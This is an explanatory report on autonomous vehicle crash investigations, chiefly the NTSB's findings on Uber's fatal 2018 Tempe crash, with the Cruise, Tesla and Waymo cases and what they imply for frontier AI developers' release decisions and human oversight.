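# Autonomous vehicle crash investigations and their lessons for frontier AI release decisions

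## What do crash investigators examine, and which cases matter here?

Autonomous vehicle crash investigations examine collisions and dangerous traffic violations by cars that drive themselves for some or all of a trip. In the United States, two federal bodies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studies why a crash happened, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. Law firms working for the companies have also conducted reviews, and federal prosecutors have brought a criminal case against one developer. Since 2018, these inquiries have revealed which safeguards companies switched off while developing a risky technology, whom they relied on to catch mistakes, and what they told the government afterwards. Companies that build the most capable AI models face similar decisions, so these findings are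 relevant to them too.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

Much depends on whether a human or an automated system was responsible for the driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, clearly distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving. Driver assistance helps a person drive. It may maintain the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, keep it in its lane, or brake by itself when a collision is imminent (automatic emergency braking, or AEB). However many of these features a car has, the human driver remains responsible for watching the road and reacting to hazards. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, including avoiding hazards, at least within set conditions such as a mapped area or good weather.

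Engineers usually place vehicles on a six-level scale from the standards body SAE International. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, the system must handle its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop, though only inside its permitted area or conditions. Everyday language is looser, and the NTSB complained that brand names such as Tesla's Autopilot, which is driver assistance, add to public confusion about what a car can do. Specialists also use terms differently. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) uses "automated" for Level 3 and reserves "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5.

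Developers test unfinished automated systems with a safety driver (the NTSB's term is "vehicle operator") who watches the vehicle and takes over when it fails. The categories can mix, as they did in the Tempe car. The board judged that Uber, the car's developer, was aiming for Level 4, but the system was still in development, so a person in the driver's seat had to oversee it and intervene in an emergency.

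Once a company removes the safety driver, human help comes from remote assistance staff, who see the vehicle's data and can advise it but do not drive it continuously. Their advice can still determine what the car does. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example from Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while pupils were boarding, though there was no crash.

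### The main cases

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The automated system was in control, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB examined the safety driver's inattention and Uber's choices, including its decision to disable the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

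On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to federal regulators.

The Tesla crashes involved driver assistance. Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB chairman, told the US Senate that the board had investigated four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019 in which Autopilot was engaged, three of them fatal (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*). These crashes matter here for what they reveal about people who remain legally responsible for driving while a machine does most of it.

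Waymo, a sister company of Google, recalled 3,067 driverless cars in December 2025 for a software update, after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the installation was finished, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

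The evidence on these cases is uneven. As of April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases, Tempe and a low-speed shuttle crash in Las Vegas in 2017, and two open ones, both about Waymo. The NTSB investigated Tempe fully and independently. Cruise is not on the list, so public knowledge of what happened inside the company comes largely from a law firm it hired, and from regulators and prosecutors whose concern was the company's candour.

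### The NTSB: probable cause without blame

The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates accidents in aviation, rail, shipping, pipelines and road transport. Its main product is a finding of probable cause, which formally states why a crash happened without assigning fault or legal liability. It usually lists contributing factors too, and these can matter more than the probable cause. In the Tempe crash, the board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of safety drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency of people to monitor less well once they expect the automation to work). It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, roughly the shared values and competencies that shape how an organisation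 manages safety. The board also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. Of the report's 19 findings, 14 concern Uber or the governments that were supposed to supervise it, so someone who reads only the probable cause would wrongly conclude that the crash was about one distracted person.

The board can subpoena witnesses and documents under the statute reproduced in fedlexgraph's *Chapter 11*. It also brings companies into the inquiry as "parties", as the NTSB's *The Party System* explains. Parties supply technical expertise and check the factual reports for accuracy. Their representatives answer to the NTSB, and none may hold a legal or litigation post. They may propose findings but take no part in the analysis or the writing. In Tempe the parties were two Volvo companies, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and the Arizona Department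 of Transportation. The board criticised both Uber and the Arizona department by name, so depending on a company's engineers does not seem to have made it go easy on the company in that case.

The NTSB aims to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to its publication *The Investigative Process*, and the Tempe investigation took 20. The board is selective about road crashes, which killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018. Sumwalt told the Senate that it investigates every civil aviation accident but only significant ones in other modes of transport. An NTSB highway report is a case study that can show in detail how one failure came about, but it does not estimate how often such failures occur.

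The NTSB also cannot make anyone act. It writes in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations." The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, must answer a recommendation within 90 days, but the statute on govinfo lets the Secretary refuse if the answer details the reasons. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions their makers designed them for. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would act if it saw a trend of defects. By 2019 the NTSB had marked that exchange "Open—Unacceptable Response", and it had the power to do little more.

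Federal law, in the text on govinfo, bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from a matter the report mentions. The bar applies to the board's accident report, which contains its conclusions and the probable cause. Litigants may still use the investigators' factual reports, which the board's regulations define separately in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a dispute over this distinction, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech. Co.*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. An injured person who sues a developer must therefore prove the cause from the facts, without relying on the board's judgment. This also gives companies somewhat less reason to fear cooperating.

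### NHTSA: defects and recalls

NHTSA has legal powers that the NTSB lacks. Congress authorised it to set vehicle safety standards and to require recalls of vehicles that break those standards or have safety-related defects, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG). NHTSA says manufacturers must notify it of any defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. In this field, a recall often means a software update, and the cars can stay on the road.

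NHTSA staff use complaints, company data and other reports to judge how frequent and severe a possible defect is, and they open a formal investigation if they see a trend. The agency's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists the types of investigation and their target times. A preliminary evaluation, usually the first step, should take eight months, and a deeper engineering analysis should take 18. A recall query, such as the Waymo inquiry of November 2026, checks a recall that has already taken place and should also take eight months. NHTSA publishes the main documents after removing confidential business information.

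NHTSA also has a Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. The reports give NHTSA early notice of crashes it would otherwise learn about from the news, but the first account of a crash comes from the company with the most to lose from it.

A defect investigation assesses whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, but reveals less about why managers accepted that risk. NHTSA also tends to act after something has gone wrong. In late 2019 it had no safety standards specific to automated driving and no method for assessing such systems, and Sumwalt called its position on driver assistance "reactive, rather than proactive". States, which traditionally supervise drivers and can require permits for testing, fill some of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, not NHTSA,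 suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the San Francisco crash.

### Reviews that companies commission

The day after that suspension, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access to staff and documents, and in three months they reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including internal chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, shows how much an insider can see. No outside body has published anything comparable on Cruise's internal discussions.

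The client sets the scope, however, and Quinn Emanuel's review excluded Cruise's safety processes and the safety of its vehicles. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, separately examined the technical cause of the crash. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had kept facts from them, so its conclusions about disputed meetings rely on the memories of Cruise employees and on documents from the time. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

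Who pays for an investigation can also affect what it discloses. Quinn Emanuel's clients were both Cruise and GM, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed a consequence (Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*): the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's, even though GM's urging led Cruise to finally mention the dragging in a written report to NHTSA. Smith also objected to heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which concealed even the number of cameras on the car.

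Such reviews can still be useful. Uber commissioned one after Tempe, and the NTSB attributed many of the company's later organisational changes largely to the review's recommendations. They are most useful for findings that go against the client's interest and for documents they quote directly, while their judgments about motive deserve more caution.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Criminal investigators examine only whether a person or company committed a particular offence. The NTSB does not investigate crime, and the FBI or local police take the lead if a transport disaster turns out to be a criminal act. In the Cruise case, the FBI worked with the Transportation Department's inspector general. Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets set conditions. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and accepted responsibility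 for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

That admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's review ten months earlier, which found that Cruise's leaders and employees did not intentionally mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). The two differ somewhat in scope, since the law firm considered a series of briefings, several of which included attempts to play the full video, while the charge concerned a written crash report that omitted the dragging. Even so, the firm's finding on intent is not conclusive. The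 agreement is also imperfect evidence, because it was negotiated and never tested at trial. Prosecutors settled partly because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly and chosen to publish the findings, which gives other companies a motive to do the same once they are already under government investigation.

Civil suits are about who must pay for a harm. Each side can demand documents from the other, but many suits settle before those documents become public.

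### Carrying a finding over to AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A release decision is the developer's choice about whether to make a model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. Harm can occur before a release, as it did in Tempe, where a prototype car still being tested killed a person who had no part in the testing.

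Cars and language models are very different machines, so a general likeness between the two industries does not show that a crash finding applies to AI. A finding applies if the mechanism behind it is also present at an AI developer. For example, the NTSB found that Uber removed a layer of protection when it disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber had switched off an independent safeguard and left a fallible person to cover the gap. The finding also applies to an AI developer that turns off a monitoring system and relies on an employee to notice trouble. The board's finding about where the pedestrian chose to cross does not apply, because it depends on a road. Applying this test requires an investigator's account of what happened at the vehicle company and some record that the same thing happens at the AI developer.

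## How did disabled safeguards contribute to the Uber crash in Tempe?

Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg from about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her. None of its sensors had failed, but its software mispredicted where she would go for more than four seconds. By the time it registered an imminent collision, only hard braking could have helped. Uber had switched off one system capable of hard braking and restricted the other. Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*.

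### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a modified 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV. Shortly before 10 p.m. it was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand through lane, at about the 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, where there was street lighting but no crosswalk. The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Uber's software classified each object these sensors detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and predicted its path. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or course.

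The table condenses the timeline that the NTSB built from the car's recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
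| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency registered, braking withheld |
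| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver takes the steering wheel |

The changing categories did so much damage because the software predicted an object's movement from its tracking history, meaning its recorded positions, and a goal that depended on its category. The software gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object in the "other" category no goal and assumed that the object would stay where it was. Each time the category changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again.

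The sensors had recorded a series of positions that showed someone moving steadily towards the car's lane, but the software discarded the earlier positions each time it reclassified the object. Even when it kept a category long enough to build up some history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the lane-following goal led it to predict a path alongside the car. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to pass the object on the right, the direction Herzberg was walking, and within 0.3 seconds that plan had become impossible.

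The car slowed by about 5 mph before the impact because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route, not in response to the pedestrian. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, gives slightly different figures (detection at about 6 seconds before impact, the emergency at 1.3 seconds), which early accounts repeat.

### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even the correct classification might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The software lacked both a stable classification of Herzberg and a rule that people sometimes cross in the middle of a block,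 and it needed one of them to predict her path.

In its analysis of this flaw, the NTSB writes that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them a goal of jaywalking. Other accounts are less precise. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and one passage of the board's final report also attributes the misclassification to the lack of a crosswalk.

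Uber knew that people crossed at the crash site and in places like it, but its software had no way to anticipate jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber trained safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and several drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the automated system was driving. Four signs on the median at the site told people to use the crosswalk, and ten years of records showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch. But the median also had brick paving that looked like a path, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day after the crash, though a nearby musical event probably inflated the number.

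In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that companies testing autonomous cars should expect them to fail, so the missing safety measures matter more than the failure to recognise one pedestrian. The NTSB likewise accepted that a system under development will misclassify things, and asked what other layers of protection would work when it did. But Raji and Dobbe overstate their case by calling Uber's poor safety culture the official cause of the crash, when the board said it underlay the contributing factors.

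### Volvo's warning and braking systems

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Volvo markets as City Safety. Both could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person drove the car, but switched off whenever the safety driver engaged Uber's system. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to disable them.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records two reasons the companies gave for disabling Volvo's automatic braking. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so there was a high chance that one system would misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for ranking commands if both systems ordered braking at once. Neither reason concerned false alarms, although early coverage suggested otherwise. *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, a short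 news item from the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, states that Uber disabled the Volvo system to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". In the NTSB's preliminary account, Uber gave that reason for a separate decision to restrict emergency braking in its own software.

Volvo later simulated what its systems would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 versions of Herzberg's movements that varied her walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. Assuming the driver didn't react, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

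These results come from the company that made the brakes, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The results also seem optimistic given the system's stated limits. The NTSB reports that City Safety could avoid pedestrian collisions or make them less severe at speeds up to 43 mph, and could slow the car by at most 28 mph. The car was traveling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and an impact below 10 mph would require slowing it by more than 33 mph.

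Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model as the Tempe car at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph, slower than the Tempe car was travelling. Claims Journal (2018) quotes David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research group, as saying it was "possible" that Herzberg would have lived if the Volvo system had been able to intervene.

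The NTSB wrote that the disabled Volvo systems might have prevented or at least mitigated the crash, but it did not find that they would certainly have saved the pedestrian.

### One second of withheld braking

With Volvo's systems off, Uber's software was the only automatic means of braking, and Uber had limited how it could respond to an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or would require the braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Engineers call this rate of build-up "jerk", and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. Braking at 7 m/s² is firm, taking about 16 mph off a car's speed every second, but police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road.

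When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver at the start of that second. The NTSB is explicit about this, although IEEE Spectrum's article says otherwise.

If the danger remained after the one-second delay and braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits. If braking within them could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

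These rules also worked badly together. An emergency was, by definition, already beyond the limits when suppression began. After another second at nearly full speed, avoiding the collision would take even harder braking, unless the other person had moved out of the way or the software had found a path around them. The system would therefore almost never brake hard by itself in an emergency if the hazard stayed in the way. This may explain why Uber told investigators early on that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving.

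In Tempe, the software suppressed its response from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When the suppression ended, the allowed braking still could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The safety driver, who had been looking down towards her phone, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

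### An estimate of what braking could have done

The NTSB published enough data to estimate roughly how much each restriction mattered. The figures below are the author's estimates, not the NTSB's, and assume that braking began when the software registered the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

The car was then travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact, based on the distance it covered at the recorded speeds. Stopping from speed v within distance d requires braking at v²/2d, which here is about 8.5 m/s². That is more than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but slightly less than the 9 m/s² that the police measured. In theory, the car could just have stopped if full braking had begun instantly. Real brakes take time to build up force, so it would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

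| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened in the crash | 39 mph (recorded) |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
| Building towards 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit at the time | 35 mph |
| Building to 7 m/s² at 20 m/s³, Uber's limit after the crash | 24 mph |

The 18 mph figure comes from the standard formula for speed after constant braking, √(v² − 2ad), where v is the initial speed, a is the braking rate and d is the distance travelled. The other two figures account for the time braking takes to build up. If braking increases at a steady rate j, then after t seconds the car's speed is v − ½jt² and it has travelled vt − ⅙jt³. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², but the car covers the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds, so it hits her before then. At 20 m/s³, braking reaches the maximum in 0.35 seconds,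 with about 15 metres still to go.

The one-second delay, called action suppression, was only part of the problem. If Uber had removed it and allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash, but still limited how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would have fallen by only about 4 mph. Most of the benefit depended on also letting the brakes come on faster. After the delay, no setting could have done much, because only about 3.5 metres were left and the impact speed would have been about 37 mph even with instant braking at 7 m/s².

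The estimate leaves out some details that would improve the results. The car was already slowing slightly for its turn, which would take another 2 to 4 mph off the two figures that include build-up. With ideal braking at 7 m/s², the car would also have reached the same point about 0.4 seconds later. A pedestrian walks roughly half a metre in that time, so a few of these impacts might have been near misses. On the other hand, the calculation ignores any lag between a braking command and the brakes' response.

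In a Radionavigation Laboratory news item, Todd Humphreys estimated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds, giving Herzberg a better chance of surviving. That matches constant braking at 6.5 m/s², the preliminary report's threshold for emergency braking. But his estimate assumes the car would still have reached her in 1.3 seconds. Braking would have delayed it, so at that rate it would have been going slower than 24 mph when it reached her.

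By the same arithmetic, the Volvo warning that Uber switched off could have helped the driver far more than an alert added to Uber's own emergency procedure. The blog post *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* counts Uber's failure to build an alert for inattentive safety drivers among the company's technology failures, but an alert at the start of action suppression would have come very late. A driver who had the brakes fully on one second after it sounded would have had about 3.5 metres left. In Volvo's simulations, its warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact. The same reaction would then have left about 28 metres, enough for a full stop, which needed about 21.

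### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018. By then it had solved the interference problem by moving its own radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo to set rules for which system had priority when both ordered braking. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Engineers from the two companies were thus able to remove the obstacle that had justified switching off the safeguards, although the NTSB does not say how long this work took or whether anyone had proposed it before the crash.

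Uber's internal audit after the crash also recommended that test cars carry an independent backup system to brake automatically in common situations where a collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. In June 2019, Uber unveiled a new test SUV, developed jointly with Volvo, that used all of Volvo's existing safety features and added Uber's systems on top (The Truth About Cars, 2019).

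Uber also changed its own software so that it kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian meant to cross outside a crosswalk. The updated software no longer withheld braking in an emergency, braked hard even if that would only make a crash less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast.

Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that the software correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. At that distance the car could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², so the emergency procedure would not have been triggered. This suggests that better prediction alone could have prevented the crash. But Uber ran the test itself, on an event its engineers already knew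 in detail, and the new software included other changes. The test provides little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation, which is when an independent backup is most useful.

Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The lower speed was itself a substantial safeguard. The Tempe car had 22 metres in which to stop, and the author estimates that a car travelling at 25 mph would need about 16, even under Uber's old braking limits, if it started braking at once.

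### The case for suppressing false alarms

Uber withheld braking because its unfinished software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company told the NTSB that it feared these false detections would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. A car that brakes violently without cause can be hit from behind or throw its occupants forward. A safety driver can, in principle, tell a real hazard from a false one, so a short delay gives the driver a chance to decide.

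Other cars had a milder version of the same problem. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes engineers driving a Tesla Model 3 for 180 miles on public roads with driver assistance on. The car slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them where tree shadows fell across the road. The braking was gentle and caused no danger, but IIHS warned that unnecessary braking could lead to crashes in heavy traffic, especially if it was more forceful.

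Uber's crash history is consistent with the concern that false alarms could cause rear-end collisions. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. However, the NTSB does not link these collisions to false alarms, and drivers also rear-end cars that have stopped for good reason.

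The NTSB wrote that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since false alarms are to be expected in a system under development. It objected to Uber combining this delay with a rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash, after already switching off Volvo's independent system. These choices left a single safety driver as the main protection in an emergency, and Uber had no dedicated safety department to examine their combined effect. The NTSB concluded that the danger posed by an unfinished system's flaws depends on the other layers of protection around it. Uber could have kept the delay and still run Volvo's system as a backup, once it had dealt with the radar and brake-command problems.

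Uber's later experience also weakens the argument for the delay. The company first shortened the suppression period, testing the effects as it went, and then removed it. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But Uber ran those tests at up to 25 mph, alongside many other software changes, and reported the result itself. The tests do not show how often the same car would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph in Tempe.

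## Why did human supervisors fail to catch the automation's errors?

Uber's decisions about braking left the safety driver as the main protection in Tempe, and she spent the last seconds before the crash looking down. Her inattention was extreme, but Uber could have predicted it, because decades of experiments have found that people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works. Yet Uber had taken the second person out of its cars and rarely checked on the remaining one. The NTSB has found similar lapses among ordinary drivers using Tesla's and Ford's driver assistance.

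### What the safety driver was doing

About 15 minutes before the trip, a camera inside the car recorded the safety driver taking a phone from her backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console. Police obtained records from a streaming service showing that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive.

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that the operator spent 34 per cent of that time looking towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. It happened on the previous lap of the route, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue as the crash. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her final look began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds.

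The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the tablet that controlled Uber's system. But the tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. No camera recorded the phone's screen, so the board inferred what she was looking at from her gaze and the streaming records.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped. The car's video makes the road look darker than it was, and investigators who visited at night found the street lighting sufficient. A police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet, although the officer knew where to look. The main difficulty was a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane, so even a careful driver might have missed Herzberg when the sensors first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The car reached a straight stretch of road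 3.9 seconds before impact, when she was already in the lane to its left. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking.

That estimate looks cautious. The board appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time available, but a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at its original speed. By the author's calculation, full braking could have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before the original moment of impact, which would give an attentive driver about 3 to 4.5 seconds. The safety driver looked up about 1 second before impact, which was too late to stop by either calculation.

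### Why people stop watching

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This complacency affects experts as well as novices, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure people's tendency toward it.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* with 24 adults and a computer flight simulation. The participants steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults, which occurred 16 times every ten minutes. The software missed some faults, and the researchers told the participants to catch those themselves.

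For one group, the software caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 or 56 per cent. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups began at about the same standard, but people with the changeable software were soon catching more than 80 per cent of its misses, while people with the steady software caught far fewer. When the researchers switched off the software's fault detection altogether for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still did worse than the other group.

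A follow-up paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reported two experiments with 40 people. The gap in catching failures appeared after about 20 minutes, but only when participants had other tasks. People who only had to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was.

These experiments do not quite support the NTSB's broader claim that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent. In 1992, unvarying reliability harmed monitoring. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in monitoring between people whose software always caught 56 per cent of faults and those whose software always caught 87.5 per cent. The board relied on other research for its claim, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several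 studies that support it. In one, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

One plausible reason is that the errors were rare. In the simulation, software that caught 87.5 per cent of the faults missed one every five minutes, which its user then had to find. Software that caught 99 per cent would have missed about one an hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of the research, reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours and that users of very reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. However, reliability may not be the whole explanation. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found that people's minds wandered just as much whether the automation was reliable or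 not, though it had only 16 participants.

Worse monitoring can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a hypothetical car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its safety driver misses 5 per cent of them, so one error gets through every 2,000 miles. Engineers then reduce the errors to one every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses half, so one still gets through every 2,000 miles. If attention declines less steeply, the roads do become safer. But a company cannot assume that people will keep catching the same share of errors as the machine improves, whether they are supervising a car or reviewing the work of AI agents.

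### How Uber weakened supervision

When the Tempe safety driver began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in every test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's planned path and tagged anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that made tagging simpler, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both jobs, which allowed it to run more cars.

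The board accepted that the tablet made tagging easier but concluded that merging the two operators' jobs removed a layer of protection. A second person might have spotted the hazard, and their presence would have reminded the driver to watch the road. The driver, now alone, also had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. In the 1993 experiments, people overlooked failures only when they had other tasks, which suggests why the extra work matters. Tagging did not directly cause the Tempe crash, though, because the safety driver had no entries to make in the 19 minutes before it.

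Removing the second person from the car also undermined Uber's system for finding misconduct. The company encouraged safety drivers to report colleagues who broke its rules, but a driver working alone had no colleague watching her, and nobody ever reported the Tempe driver.

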